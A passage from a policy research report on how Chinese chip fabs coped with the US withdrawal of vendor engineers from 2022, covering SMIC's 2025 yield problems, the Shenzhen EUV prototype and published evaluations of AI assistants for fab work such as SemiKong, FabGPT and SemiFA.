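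YMTC also lost some of its own employees. Benzinga, relaying the Financial Times, reported that Americans were leaving core technical posts at the company, including some who had been key to its breakthroughs in flash memory. Its long-serving chief executive, Simon Yang, who held a US passport, had stepped down shortly before the rule. Yang and his colleagues knew YMTC's process, while the vendor engineers from Lam knew Lam's machines and had seen them at work in many other fabs.

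The withdrawal cost the vendors money too. Applied Materials estimated that the new regulations would reduce its sales for the quarter by about $400 million, plus or minus $150 million, according to S&P Global, or about 6% of what it would otherwise have sold. The US government also lost some outside observers who could see where a machine was and what it made. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned vendors' on-site staff in response to a concern that Chinese fabs might secretly resell machines to military producers.

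### What a vendor engineer does

American export law divides the "use" of a machine into operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Vendor engineers may be involved in all six. The machine arrives in pieces, and engineers assemble it, connect it to power, gases and vacuum pumps, and run acceptance tests to show that it performs as the contract requires. They then tune it for the customer's chips. For the next ten or twenty years they return to do scheduled maintenance, find faults, replace parts and update the software.

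The work draws on four kinds of resource. The first is written knowledge, such as manuals, drawings and checklists, and the customer usually has a good deal of it. The second is practised judgement, which engineers learn on the job, such as how to tell a harmless drift from the start of a failure. The third is the vendor's private data, including source code, design tolerances and the service records of all its other customers. The fourth is physical parts. Most tasks need more than one of these, and the table gives a rough estimate for the typical case.

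| Task | What the engineer does | Needs most | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Assembles and connects the machine and checks that it runs | Written knowledge | Practised judgement |
| Acceptance tests | Shows on test wafers that the machine meets its specification | Written knowledge | Vendor's private data, if the machine falls short |
| Tuning | Adjusts the process recipe until the result suits the customer's chip | Practised judgement | Vendor's private data |
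| Scheduled maintenance | Cleans the machine, replaces worn parts and returns it to service | Written knowledge | Physical parts and practised judgement |
| Fault diagnosis | Works out why the results have drifted or the machine has stopped | Practised judgement | Vendor's private data, above all for rare faults |
| Software updates | Corrects errors in the control software and adds functions | Vendor's private data | Written knowledge |
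| Replacing a failed part | Supplies the part, fits it and realigns the machine | Physical part | Practised judgement |

Private data matters most for rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs on each machine about once in a hundred years of operation. A fab with ten of these machines will see it about once a decade, and has roughly a three in four chance of not seeing it in any three-year period. A vendor with a thousand machines in service sees it about ten times a year. Its engineers will recognise the fault at once, while the fab's engineers, however able, will probably be diagnosing it for the first time. Fabs could close part of this gap by pooling their records, but competitors are often reluctant to do that.

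An AI assistant that has the manuals has most of the written knowledge, but so does the fab, and no assistant can supply parts. An assistant's value to the fab therefore depends mainly on how much practised judgement and private data it can replace, and on whether the fab has already found either elsewhere.

### SMIC's production trouble in early 2025

People most often cite the case of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, as evidence of harm. In February 2025 SMIC forecast revenue growth of 6% to 8% over the previous quarter. In May it reported growth of 1.8%, and its shares fell.

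Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, explained the shortfall on a call with investors. According to SMM's *Direct Coverage of SMIC's Earnings Call* (2025), he said that something unexpected during annual maintenance had reduced process precision and yield. He also said that SMIC, while checking equipment, had found that some machines needed to perform better, which caused further swings in yield. Gao and Yeo, in *China's top chipmaker SMIC plunges after projecting lower sales*, report that he called the incident an isolated event whose effects would last another four or five months.

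The table shows where the loss fell. It combines the results that SMIC (2025) filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange in May and those its executives gave on the August call, transcribed in Alpha Spread's *Q2-2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

| | Oct to Dec 2024 | Jan to Mar 2025 | Apr to Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,207 million | $2,247 million | $2,209 million |
| Change on previous quarter | | up 1.8% | down 1.7% |
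| Change SMIC had forecast | | up 6% to 8% | down 4% to 6% |
| Wafers shipped (8-inch equivalent) | 1.99 million | 2.29 million | 2.39 million |
| Share of capacity in use | 85.5% | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| Gross margin | 22.6% | 22.5% | 20.4% |

SMIC shipped 15% more wafers in the first quarter than in the previous one, and its fabs were busier, but its revenue per wafer fell by about 9%, based on the figures in its filing. Part of that fall reflects a shift towards cheaper 8-inch wafers. Zhao also said that SMIC had cut prices to reassure customers, since a wafer with fewer working chips is worth less to them. In the second quarter the average price fell by another 6.4%, which the company attributed to "production fluctuations" and changes in the mix of products.

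None of this shows that missing vendor engineers were the cause, and Zhao did not blame them. That connection came from a press article, Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*, which said that American toolmakers are not allowed to service their advanced machines in China. It reasoned that SMIC's own engineers were not formally qualified for the work, "so unfortunate incidents may occur". Other details in the article conflict with the company's account. It reported stable prices and lower shipments, when prices had fallen and shipments had risen. It also inferred that SMIC had taken between $30 million and $75 million from its research budget to fix the new machines. Zhao said urgent orders had taken capacity away from research, according to the minutes in Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Minutes)* (2025).

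The inference is still a reasonable guess. A fab would normally call the vendor for annual maintenance and for checking new machines. SMIC also had good reason not to disclose any dependence on foreign engineers, since doing so would have worried customers and encouraged Washington to tighten the rule. The closest it came was to include shortages in "software and service supports" in the standard list of risks in its filing.

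But other causes could have produced the same problems. The American restrictions were more than two years old by early 2025, so they do not explain why the trouble came then. Zhao did not say who made the machines that performed poorly. If some were new Chinese models, their faults may have come from immature design. Tom's Hardware suggested that toolmakers may have hurried deliveries and skipped the usual assembly and testing at their own factories. Vendor engineers might have fixed such faults sooner, but their absence would not have caused them.

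Even if the missing engineers caused the entire shortfall, it was modest for SMIC as a whole. First-quarter revenue was about $90 million to $140 million below the forecast, or 4% to 6%. The second quarter was better than SMIC had feared. A year later SMIC had record quarterly revenue of more than $3 billion, according to *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. These totals could hide a much larger loss on SMIC's most advanced lines, which account for a small part of its wafers and receive the least vendor help. SMIC does not publish yields for those lines.

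Other evidence of harm is broader but does not isolate the effect of losing know-how. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) cites three people with knowledge of China's chip programme who said that export restrictions had slowed progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Those restrictions covered machines and parts as well as people. A fab that cannot buy the best lithography machine will make fewer advanced chips whether or not anyone services its older ones.

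### How the fabs replaced their vendors

Written knowledge was the easiest of the four needs to meet, because a fab keeps its manuals when the engineers leave. Its staff had also worked beside those engineers, some for many years.

Fabs and the state hired people who already had practised judgement. SMIC had done so well before the rule. Liang Mong-song, its co-chief executive since 2017, had earlier developed advanced processes at TSMC in Taiwan and at Samsung in South Korea. From 2019 the government recruited semiconductor experts abroad more systematically. Reuters found policy documents that listed home-purchase subsidies and signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). An open market in independent engineers has also grown. Tom's Hardware described how Chinese fabs use these engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, to fit and calibrate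 replacement parts on older ASML machines.

Chinese fabs got parts from stockpiles and second-hand dealers. In the weeks around the rule, YMTC tried to buy all the equipment and spares it could from its American suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*, although it was unclear whether its own engineers could install them. The trade later became more organised, and Tom's Hardware listed wafer stages (the moving tables that carry the wafer), optical elements and sensors among the components that fabs had found through secondary markets. Some came from machines that dealers had dismantled outside China.

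The vendor's private data is harder to buy, but the fabs kept some of it because the Dutch and Japanese governments had not matched the American rule. In April 2024 American officials were pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing machines in China. Fortune (2024) noted that this could hurt Chinese chipmakers because lithography machines need constant maintenance. Servicing continued, however. McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to a US House committee that incomplete Dutch and Japanese controls still gave advanced Chinese fabs access to tools, components and servicing. FDD (2026), a Washington research group that favours stricter controls, reported that ASML had serviced installed machines and that Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, had sold key inputs to Chinese firms.

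In December 2025 Fudzilla reported that ASML's engineers could maintain machines in China but could not improve their speed or overlay accuracy by more than one per cent. Overlay is how precisely a machine lines up one printed layer with the layer below. Independent engineers' upgrades aimed at the improvements ASML could not provide, and small gains in overlay can raise yields across a whole production line. In August 2026, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026), Washington was preparing to press for an end to most of ASML's maintenance work in China under a proposed law, the MATCH Act.

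Because of these arrangements, the expertise available without AI differs from one machine to the next, even inside a single fab. An AI assistant adds little to the routine maintenance of a lithography machine that a Dutch engineer still services. It adds more for an American etching or inspection machine, whose vendor has withdrawn its engineers, although the fab may already have hired someone who used to work on that model.

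YMTC's output gives some idea of how well the substitutes worked. In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, found YMTC memory with 232 layers in a commercial storage drive, well above the rule's threshold of 128. YMTC had announced the design before October 2022, so the discovery shows that it could keep an advanced line running, but it is weaker evidence about whether YMTC could develop a new one without its vendors.

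### Older machines and more steps

To make chips that the controls aimed to prevent, fabs also had to get finer patterns out of the lithography machines they had. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure (half the distance from one line to the next) is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a film of water under the lens. With a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, they cannot print a half-pitch below about 36 nm in a single exposure. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. These use light of 13.5 nm with an NA of 0.33, and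 their limit is about 10 nm.

The name "7 nm" no longer describes any actual dimension of a chip, and the finest wiring in that generation has a half-pitch of roughly 20 nm. A fab without EUV machines can still make this wiring through multipatterning, which splits one dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and requires extra processing. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found that Chinese chipmakers were using multipatterning to produce restricted chips. Export rules kept the best DUV machines out of China but stopped only certain named companies from buying the less advanced ones.

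Multipatterning makes good tuning more valuable, because each extra step can introduce defects. Take the 500-step process described earlier and suppose that multipatterning adds 100 steps, each as likely to cause a defect as the existing ones. A well-tuned fab goes from 0.1 defects per square centimetre to 0.12, and the yield of its 6 cm² chips falls from about 55% to 49%. A badly tuned fab goes from 0.5 to 0.6, and its yield falls from about 5% to under 3%. The well-tuned fab therefore loses one in nine of its working chips, while the badly tuned one loses nearly half. Each additional exposure must also line up with the previous ones, so overlay errors do more damage.

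SMIC made the technique work. In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main chip SMIC made with a 7 nm-class process. The phone surprised many people in Washington because the 2022 rules aimed to keep Chinese fabs from making processors at 16/14 nm or below. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that SMIC used the same class of process for Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip.

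The phone is limited evidence about the effect of losing vendor engineers, because TechInsights had found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining computer in July 2022, before the engineers left. TSMC had also shown in 2018 that a fab could make 7 nm chips in volume with DUV machines alone, so SMIC knew that the approach worked. SMIC's later progress is a better test. In December 2025 TechInsights identified a denser SMIC process in a newer Huawei phone, although it was still well short of the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung. SMIC had kept improving after the American engineers left, but more slowly than the leading firms, and with Dutch help still available for at least some lithography machines.

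The boundary between restricted and unrestricted fabs also looks less firm in practice than in the rules. SemiAnalysis describes an automated overhead track that carries wafers between two SMIC buildings. The United States restricts one building, which works on advanced chips, but the other can import equipment because it officially makes only older chips. If wafers do move between them, a vendor engineer who lawfully services a machine in the second building may be helping to make chips for the first.

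### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The most ambitious substitute is a Chinese EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with knowledge of the project, that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Chinese authorities did not respond to questions, and no outside expert has publicly examined the machine.

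The team included former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired, who had sensitive knowledge and faced fewer professional constraints. Both sources said reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without them. Lin Nan, once head of light-source technology at ASML, led a group at an optics institute in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. ASML binds its employees to confidentiality but cannot control where they go next, and winning in court may not stop them. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer, who declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continued working in Beijing with government support.

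Intermediary companies bought components for the project on the second-hand market, and the builders salvaged others from older ASML machines. Besides the veterans, about 100 recent graduates worked on taking apart and rebuilding components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera filmed each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembled a component received a bonus. The footage records some of what vendor engineers know, and the practice trains the graduates to do the job later without it.

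The project differs from the Soviet weapons plants in one respect. If Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, secrecy should have slowed it down, since the Shenzhen recruits worked under false names and Huawei kept its chip teams apart. The team still produced EUV light. Money and a large number of engineers may have made up for the secrecy, or the secrecy may cause problems later, when separate groups have to combine their parts into a reliable machine.

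The project mainly lacked optical systems. The researchers had struggled to obtain ones like those the German firm Zeiss supplies to ASML, which contain mirrors that take months to make. A Chinese institute had managed to bring EUV light into the prototype's optics, but the optics still needed much refinement. In the table's terms, the gap is a physical part, but the part is missing because few people know how to make it. Withholding a component therefore often withholds know-how one step further up the supply chain, where an AI assistant might be of some use to people trying to reproduce the component.

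ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that it took nearly two decades, until 2019, to produce commercially available chips. If the Chinese team has working chips by 2030, it will have gone from prototype to chips in about five years, although a first working chip is an easier goal than a commercial one. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, said part of the reason is that commercial EUV already exists, so the team is not "starting from zero".

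Reuters reported in 2026 that China had started producing its own immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC needs for multipatterning, while its more complex EUV prototype remained years from production. Chinese fabs still buy many DUV machines from ASML, which drew about 16% of its net sales from China in the first half of the year. But a fab that buys a Chinese machine also gets Chinese vendor engineers, and the American rule on US persons does not apply to most of them.

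## 2023 to 2026: AI assistants built for chip factories

Chinese fabs replaced their vendors mainly with hired engineers, stockpiled parts and second-hand machines. Over the same years, researchers tried to put some of a process engineer's skill into software. They began with algorithms that search for good recipes and moved on to language models that analyze defect images, retrieve old cases and write reports. Toolmakers, chipmakers and universities in several countries have published such systems, but few have reported results from a working fab.

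### A contest between engineers and algorithms

In March 2023, a few months after Lam Research began withdrawing engineers from YMTC, Lam researchers published an experiment in *Nature* that estimated the monetary value of process expertise. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki et al., 2023) turned recipe development into a game. The player has to find a recipe for one etching step, which cuts a deep, narrow hole through a layer of silicon dioxide. For each recipe, a simulator returns measurements and a cross-section of the hole, and the game ends when every measurement is within its target. The game uses a simulator because real wafers would have cost more than $1,000 per experiment and vary too much for a fair comparison between players.

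The score is the money that a player would have spent:

cost = $1,000 × (recipes tried + batches submitted)

The charge per recipe covers the wafer and its measurement, and the charge per batch covers running the machine. Only about one random recipe in 33,000 meets the target, so guessing does not work.

Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They submitted about four recipes at a time and nearly always changed only one or two settings between recipes. All progressed quickly at first, then struggled to get every measurement right at once. The senior engineers spent roughly half as much as the juniors for the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

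Three computer algorithms then played the same game. They were not language models and knew nothing about etching. All three used Bayesian optimisation, a common method when each trial is expensive. After each result, the algorithm updates its estimate of how far every possible recipe would land from the target, and of how uncertain that estimate is. In the most successful of the three, the next recipe x is the one with the lowest value of

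μ(x) − κ × σ(x)

Here μ(x) is the predicted distance from the target, σ(x) is the uncertainty, and κ sets the weight given to exploring. The algorithm may therefore try a recipe because the prediction is good or because it has little data on that region. Each algorithm began with 32 random recipes and played 100 times. Only 13 of the 300 games cost less than the best engineer's $105,000. The team let one of the losing games run to the end, and it cost $739,000.

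The algorithms did much better when they took over from the expert partway through. The team tried five handover points and gave the algorithms a narrower range of settings, chosen by the expert. After the earliest handover, the algorithms still lost to the expert more often than not. At the third point, the best algorithm finished for a median total of $52,000, about half the expert's cost. Later handovers cost more because the expert's last recipes added expense but gave the algorithm little useful information.

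A random recipe had a 0.27% chance of meeting the target within the expert's narrower range, compared with 0.003% in the full range. The expert's choice of range therefore improved the odds about ninetyfold before any tuning. Engineers find this kind of judgement hard to write down.

The size of the saving is less certain than the pattern. The benchmark was a single game by the best of six people, while each algorithm had 100 games. The cost formula also favoured the engineers, who paid $1,250 per recipe when they sent four together, while the algorithms sent one at a time and paid $2,000. In the announcement of a later APS talk on the study, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the speaker described the simulator as "not precisely predictive".

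Kanarik and colleagues expect that algorithms could take over earlier when a process only needs retuning, for instance when engineers move it to another machine, though the team did not simulate this case. Retuning is much of what a fab asks of vendor engineers, so this is the study's most useful point for a fab without them. But Lam's simulator is proprietary, and Lam calibrated it with existing process data. A fab with no such simulator would have to run the search on real wafers. Its engineers would also have to accept recipes that no one can explain, which the team thought would be hard for them.

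### Further training on technical text

The Lam algorithms failed early because they had no knowledge of the field. A language model trained on technical literature is one possible source of that knowledge. Developers adapt a general model for fab work by training it further on technical text, letting it search a company's documents, teaching it to read wafer images and machine logs, or connecting it to factory software so that it can act as an agent. Most systems combine more than one of these methods.

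*SemiKong* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used the first method. The team, which included two people from the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, trained Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on 129 books and book chapters, about 20,000 research papers and 50,000 questions with answers, many of them about etching. The team used OpenAI's models to generate the questions and answers.

On questions that mostly came from the company's experts, the larger version of SemiKong scored 24.0 points across six criteria, and plain Llama 3 of the same size scored 22.4. In a separate comparison with commercial models of the time, SemiKong scored 22.7 and the best of the others, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 22.2. Size mattered more than specialised training, since the large Llama 3 with no extra training easily beat the small SemiKong. The team did not test either version in a fab.

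These scores are weak evidence that the answers were right. A language model assigned them using criteria that the team had derived from experts' comments: clarity, practicality, brevity, logical order, use of examples, and whether the answer reads like one engineer talking to another. The criteria did not include factual correctness. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, outscored Claude 3 Opus, the largest, which suggests that the marking rewarded style.

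The training text was also public. A model can learn from it what engineers have published about etching in general, but little about how a particular machine behaves, so the lag that Collins and Thorne describe fully applies. Nguyen and colleagues present SemiKong as a foundation on which companies could build private models for their own tools. A toolmaker could do that with its service records, but a fab that has lost access to the toolmaker could not.

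### Reading wafer images

Fabs produce two main kinds of wafer inspection image that an assistant can read. A wafer map is a diagram of which chips failed, and the pattern they form (a ring, a scratch, a cluster in the centre) hints at the kind of machine responsible. An electron microscope image shows a single defect close up.

In *FabGPT*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) at Zhejiang University describe an assistant they built for microscope images. They used 2,408 images from their own fab data, about half of which had defects of four types, and kept 30% for testing. Given a defective image and a clean one, FabGPT ranked the defective one higher 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the best of six other systems.

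The team also asked each model 15 questions about every defect type and 50 questions unrelated to defects. FabGPT answered 96.9% correctly and GPT-4 answered 82.6%. Most of that gap came from naming the defect, where GPT-4 was right only 37.5% of the time. On the cause of the defect the scores were close, 97.5% for FabGPT and 90% for GPT-4. It is odd that a model could misname most defects and still get 90% on their causes, so the questions about causes may have been easy or the marking generous.

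Specialised training had a side effect on questions unrelated to the images. An earlier system that the team had trained on the same images answered only 12% of these questions, because it kept discussing the image whatever it was asked. FabGPT learned to judge whether a question concerned the image, and scored 98%.

Sorting wafer maps is easier still. *OmniVinci* (2025) describes a general model that takes in images, sound and text. After further training, the model classified a large public set of maps with 98.1% accuracy, against 97.6% and 90.8% for two earlier models. Conventional image classifiers had already reached 96% on part of the same set, so a language model adds little to the sorting itself, though it might help explain what went wrong.

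Xu and Lian (2026), two engineers at the Chinese contract chipmaker Shanghai Huahong Grace, describe a model for explaining wafer maps in *WaferSAGE*. They note that fabs forbid staff to send wafer images to outside cloud services, so they wanted a model small enough to run inside the factory. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 on about 29,000 questions and answers about public wafer maps, then tested it on 54 maps, with GPT-5 mini scoring the answers from 1 to 10.

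The small model's score rose from 3.8 before training to 6.5 after it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 7.1, and the other outside models all scored below the small model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with 6.1 and GPT-5 mini itself with 5.8. However, the team drew up both the training questions and the marking scheme from descriptions written by Gemini 3 Flash, and people then checked them. The test partly measures how closely a model agrees with Gemini 3 Flash, which would explain why the usually stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored a point lower.

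The evidence is weakest on what causes defects. The public maps label the defect pattern but don't record its cause, so the reference answers about causes were plausible guesses generated by a model. A fab confirms a diagnosis by changing something on the machine and seeing the defect disappear, which Xu and Lian could not do with public maps. In their model card, which FriendliAI reproduces, the developers recommend the model for research and prototypes and advise against using it for a final diagnosis or for automated control of manufacturing.

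### Searching records and machine logs

Knowledge of a particular factory's machines is mostly in its own records. According to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (2026), a batch of 25 wafers in an advanced fab may go through 1,000 to 2,000 steps and can leave 300 to 800 gigabytes of data if the fab keeps every image, log and measurement. In the past, fabs kept only samples or summaries. An assistant can help search the new records, but it cannot recover any details that nobody stored during the years when vendor engineers were on site.

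*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes an agent that the German chipmaker Infineon tried on its own records. It is built for engineers who examine faulty devices to find out why they failed. The agent first classifies the question, for example as a request for a likely cause or for similar past cases. It then decides what information to look for, writes a query to the database of past jobs or to the company wiki, reads the result and decides whether to search again. It can also call an image model that looks for air pockets in a chip's plastic casing.

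The team tested many versions on 15 typical questions, in more than 2,000 runs, using open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. A model scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer. Most versions averaged between 2 and 3. The best reached 3.6, which may be too high because the same model, Mixtral, wrote and scored that version's answers. The team found that the questions affected the scores more than the agent's design did, especially whether the relevant information was available.

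Infineon put the agent on its internal cloud as a working prototype, where engineers could use it and rate its answers. Dobrovsky and colleagues report no ratings and say that user studies should come next. The prototype shows that such an agent can run inside a chip company, but failure analysis takes place in a laboratory, so it does not show that the agent can help keep a production line running.

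Machine logs are closer to what a vendor engineer works with. *SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) presents a system that reads a wafer image together with alarms and sensor readings from the machine. Four separate components name the defect, propose causes, rate the severity, and suggest changes to the recipe. A final step puts the results into a report, and the whole process takes 48 seconds.

The classifier labelled 129 of 140 test images correctly (92.1%). Its most worrying mistakes were labelling five defective wafers as clean. To find out which inputs helped identify causes, Kaushik ran five cases with different information and had GPT-4o score the results from 1 to 5.

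| Information given to the system | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Image description only | 2.74 |
| Description and similar past cases | 3.33 |
| Description and machine logs | 3.73 |
| Description, past cases and machine logs | 3.60 |

Logs helped most, which fits the way engineers work. With only five cases, the small difference between the last two rows is not meaningful. Kaushik, who has worked in chip manufacturing for seven years, wrote the log entries and past cases by hand, so clues to the cause may have been easier to find than in a real log, which contains thousands of irrelevant readings. He did not test the system in a fab.

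Kaushik also tried training the language model itself on his 790 examples, but it performed worse than before. It memorised the examples and produced malformed reports on new images. He estimates that the training would need at least 5,000 real pairs of images and reports. Few organisations outside large chipmakers and toolmakers could collect that many.

### Proposals that the equipment cannot carry out

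Language models write fluent instructions whether or not a machine can follow them. Banad and Sharif (2026) warn in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* that recipe assistants can propose steps that a fab's approved tools cannot execute. They argue that an approximate answer has little value because a recipe that is 95% physically valid still ruins the wafer.

Infineon's agent made a related mistake. When Dobrovsky and colleagues had it write a full plan in advance, it often included jobs that only a person could do, such as manual electrical tests. One of the sample reports from Kaushik seems to show the same problem. The system attributed a ring of defects on a wafer from an etching machine to a fault in removing excess resist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and recommended checking the position of a nozzle. That nozzle normally belongs to the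 machine that applies the coating. The fault could have come from the earlier coating step, but the alarm the system cited as evidence came from etching. Excess resist also builds up at the wafer's rim, and this ring lay well inside it.

The usual remedy is to check each proposal and reject the bad ones. This works well for limits the fab can list, such as the gases connected to a machine or the highest temperature it allows. It works less well when the machine will run the recipe but the wafer will come out wrong, because only a good simulator or a test wafer can reveal that. If a fraction p of the proposals is sound, the fab needs 1/p trials on average to find one. At the Lam study's price of $2,000 per trial, each success costs $10,000 on average if one proposal in five is sound.

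Banad and Sharif object that rejecting a proposal teaches the model nothing, so the next one is just as likely to fail. They would rather build the physical limits into the model so that it cannot produce an invalid recipe. Their objection is strong for a system that produces each proposal independently, but weaker for an agent that can read why its last attempt failed. When one of its database queries failed, the Infineon agent received the error message and had up to two chances to correct the query. An etching machine's readings are less informative than a database's error message, but an agent could still use them.

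A harder problem is that a valid recipe does not stay valid, because process data shift whenever a fab changes a supplier, a worn part or a machine. Banad and Sharif point out that a defect classifier trained partly on artificial images can do well on a benchmark and then fail in production, because the real defects have changed and no longer match the artificial ones.

### Lingxi at Nexchip and the AI4Chip policy

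The best-known Chinese deployment on a production line is at Nexchip, a contract chipmaker in Hefei. The supplier is FutureFab (智现未来), a Chinese maker of chip-factory software that launched a language model called Lingxi in 2023. Laoyaoba, a Chinese trade site, describes the project in an undated article that reads as promotion for FutureFab. According to the article, FutureFab retrains general models such as DeepSeek on process settings, defect images and machine logs, then connects them to the factory's software. The Nexchip system predicts yield, traces defects back through a wafer's history, writes reports and can automatically put a batch on hold.

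The article gives several figures, all of which are the company's own claims.

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time for engineers to classify defects, at Nexchip | 1 hour | 1 second |
| Time to prepare a report, at Nexchip | 1 day | 1 minute |
| Accuracy of the model's reasoning after retraining | 50% | over 90% |
| Cost of maintenance with a separate maintenance agent, no customer named | | over 30% lower |

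The time savings are plausible because image-sorting software is fast, but they do not measure its accuracy. The article states that accuracy was maintained but gives no error rates, does not describe the test behind the 90% figure, and does not compare Nexchip's yield before and after. A fab that relies on a fast but inaccurate classifier could lose more wafers than it saves.

Nexchip is also an easier case than the fabs that the controls target. It mostly makes older kinds of chip, such as display drivers, and the American restriction on servicing applies to more advanced fabs. Its engineers can still get help from foreign vendors, so the project does not show what Lingxi could do in a fab that has lost that help.

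Chinese authorities want to extend such projects. In August 2026 Beijing adopted what local officials call China's first dedicated "AI4Chip" policy. It covers chip design, wafer fabrication, packaging, testing, equipment and materials (Li, 2026, *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging*). Equipment may matter most, because a Chinese toolmaker has its own design files and service records. An assistant trained on them would have the private data that a fab cannot get from an American vendor, but it would only know about Chinese machines, which have a much shorter history in use.

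### How the assistants compare with vendor engineers

The following table returns to the jobs that vendor engineers do and sets the published evidence beside each.

| Task | Evidence that software helps | What the fab would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | No published test among these systems | People to assemble and connect the machine |
| Acceptance tests | No published test among these systems | Vendor's data if the machine falls short |
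| Tuning | Algorithms halved the cost in a simulation, after an expert had started the work | An expert to begin, and test wafers |
| Scheduled maintenance | FutureFab's own claim of lower costs | Spare parts and people to fit them |
| Fault diagnosis | Good at sorting defects, moderate at finding causes | Vendor's records of rare faults |
| Software updates | No published test among these systems | Vendor's source code |
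| Replacing a failed part | No published test among these systems | The part, and someone to fit and align it |

Fault diagnosis has by far the most evidence, but the systems perform best at its easiest stages, sorting defects and drafting reports. Kaushik estimates that a whole investigation takes days to weeks, while the expert review and report take several hours once the images are ready. If an investigation takes 40 working hours and the review and report take four of them, a system that does both in under a minute shortens the investigation by about 10%. The remaining time goes to running tests, opening the machine and waiting to see whether the repair worked.

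Toolmakers had already automated defect sorting. KLA and Applied Materials, which both withdrew staff from YMTC, sell software that does it. Another classifier adds little for a fab that still runs this software. It helps more if the fab has lost the vendor's support, though an ordinary image classifier could provide most of that benefit without a language model.

The gap in vendor data is harder to close. One approach is to generate the missing data by simulation, and Wong's *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (2026) reviews several years of attempts. Wong explains that public data are scarce because advanced chipmaking is secretive and because a process that works well produces few defects to learn from. His group trained a model on simulated diodes, simple components that let current flow in one direction, and used it to infer the properties of real ones from electrical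 measurements. The model was very accurate on simulated diodes but gave absurd answers for real ones, including layers metres thick. The group greatly improved the model by adding noise to the training data and making it compress each set of measurements into a few numbers.

Simulation can therefore supply some of the general physics, but only after this kind of correction. It is less likely to supply knowledge of rare faults, because no one can simulate such a fault without already suspecting it. These faults often come from a worn seal, a bad batch of parts or a bug in the control software.

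Most of the published systems use language models from 2023 to 2025, and Xu and Lian compared models available in the spring of 2026. Later models reason much better, which could change the results, particularly for diagnosis. A strong model with the manuals, the wiring diagrams and the full log might diagnose a fault it has no record of. A direct test would use faults that vendor engineers have already repaired. Researchers would give the model the manual and the log up to when the machine stopped, then compare its diagnosis with the repair record. To measure uplift, they would also need to give the same material to the fab's own engineers without the model.

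## 2023 to 2026: Learning expert judgement from records of experts at work

Developers have taught fab assistants mainly from papers, manuals, labelled images and machine logs. These sources omit what experts never thought to write down, and many scholars of tacit knowledge assumed that text could not convey it. Since 2023 researchers have tested whether models can learn this knowledge from traces of experts' decisions, such as chats, repair notes and changed settings. A model that sees enough of these traces may be able to infer the rule an expert was following, even when the expert cannot explain the decision.

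### How a model can infer an unstated rule

The method needs records that pair a situation with what an expert did about it, and preferably with the result. A developer trains a model to predict the expert's action, giving more weight to actions that turned out well. If experienced support staff usually ask two more questions than beginners before proposing a remedy, and solve more problems as a result, the model will start to suggest the extra questions, even if nobody has noticed the habit. The rule can stay inside the model, which then advises people case by case, or a language model can read the records and write out the rule for people to learn.

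Both versions work only if the record contains whatever the expert reacted to. Suppose two faults leave identical entries in a machine's log, and an experienced engineer tells them apart by the sound of a pump. If six in ten cases need cleaning and the rest need a new part, a model given only the log can do no better than recommend cleaning every time. It will be wrong in four cases out of ten, however many records it learns from. The method therefore suits what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which could be put into words, better than skills that leave no trace in the record.

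### Customer-support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat. Sessions averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The work is similar to that of a vendor engineer who diagnoses faults by telephone.

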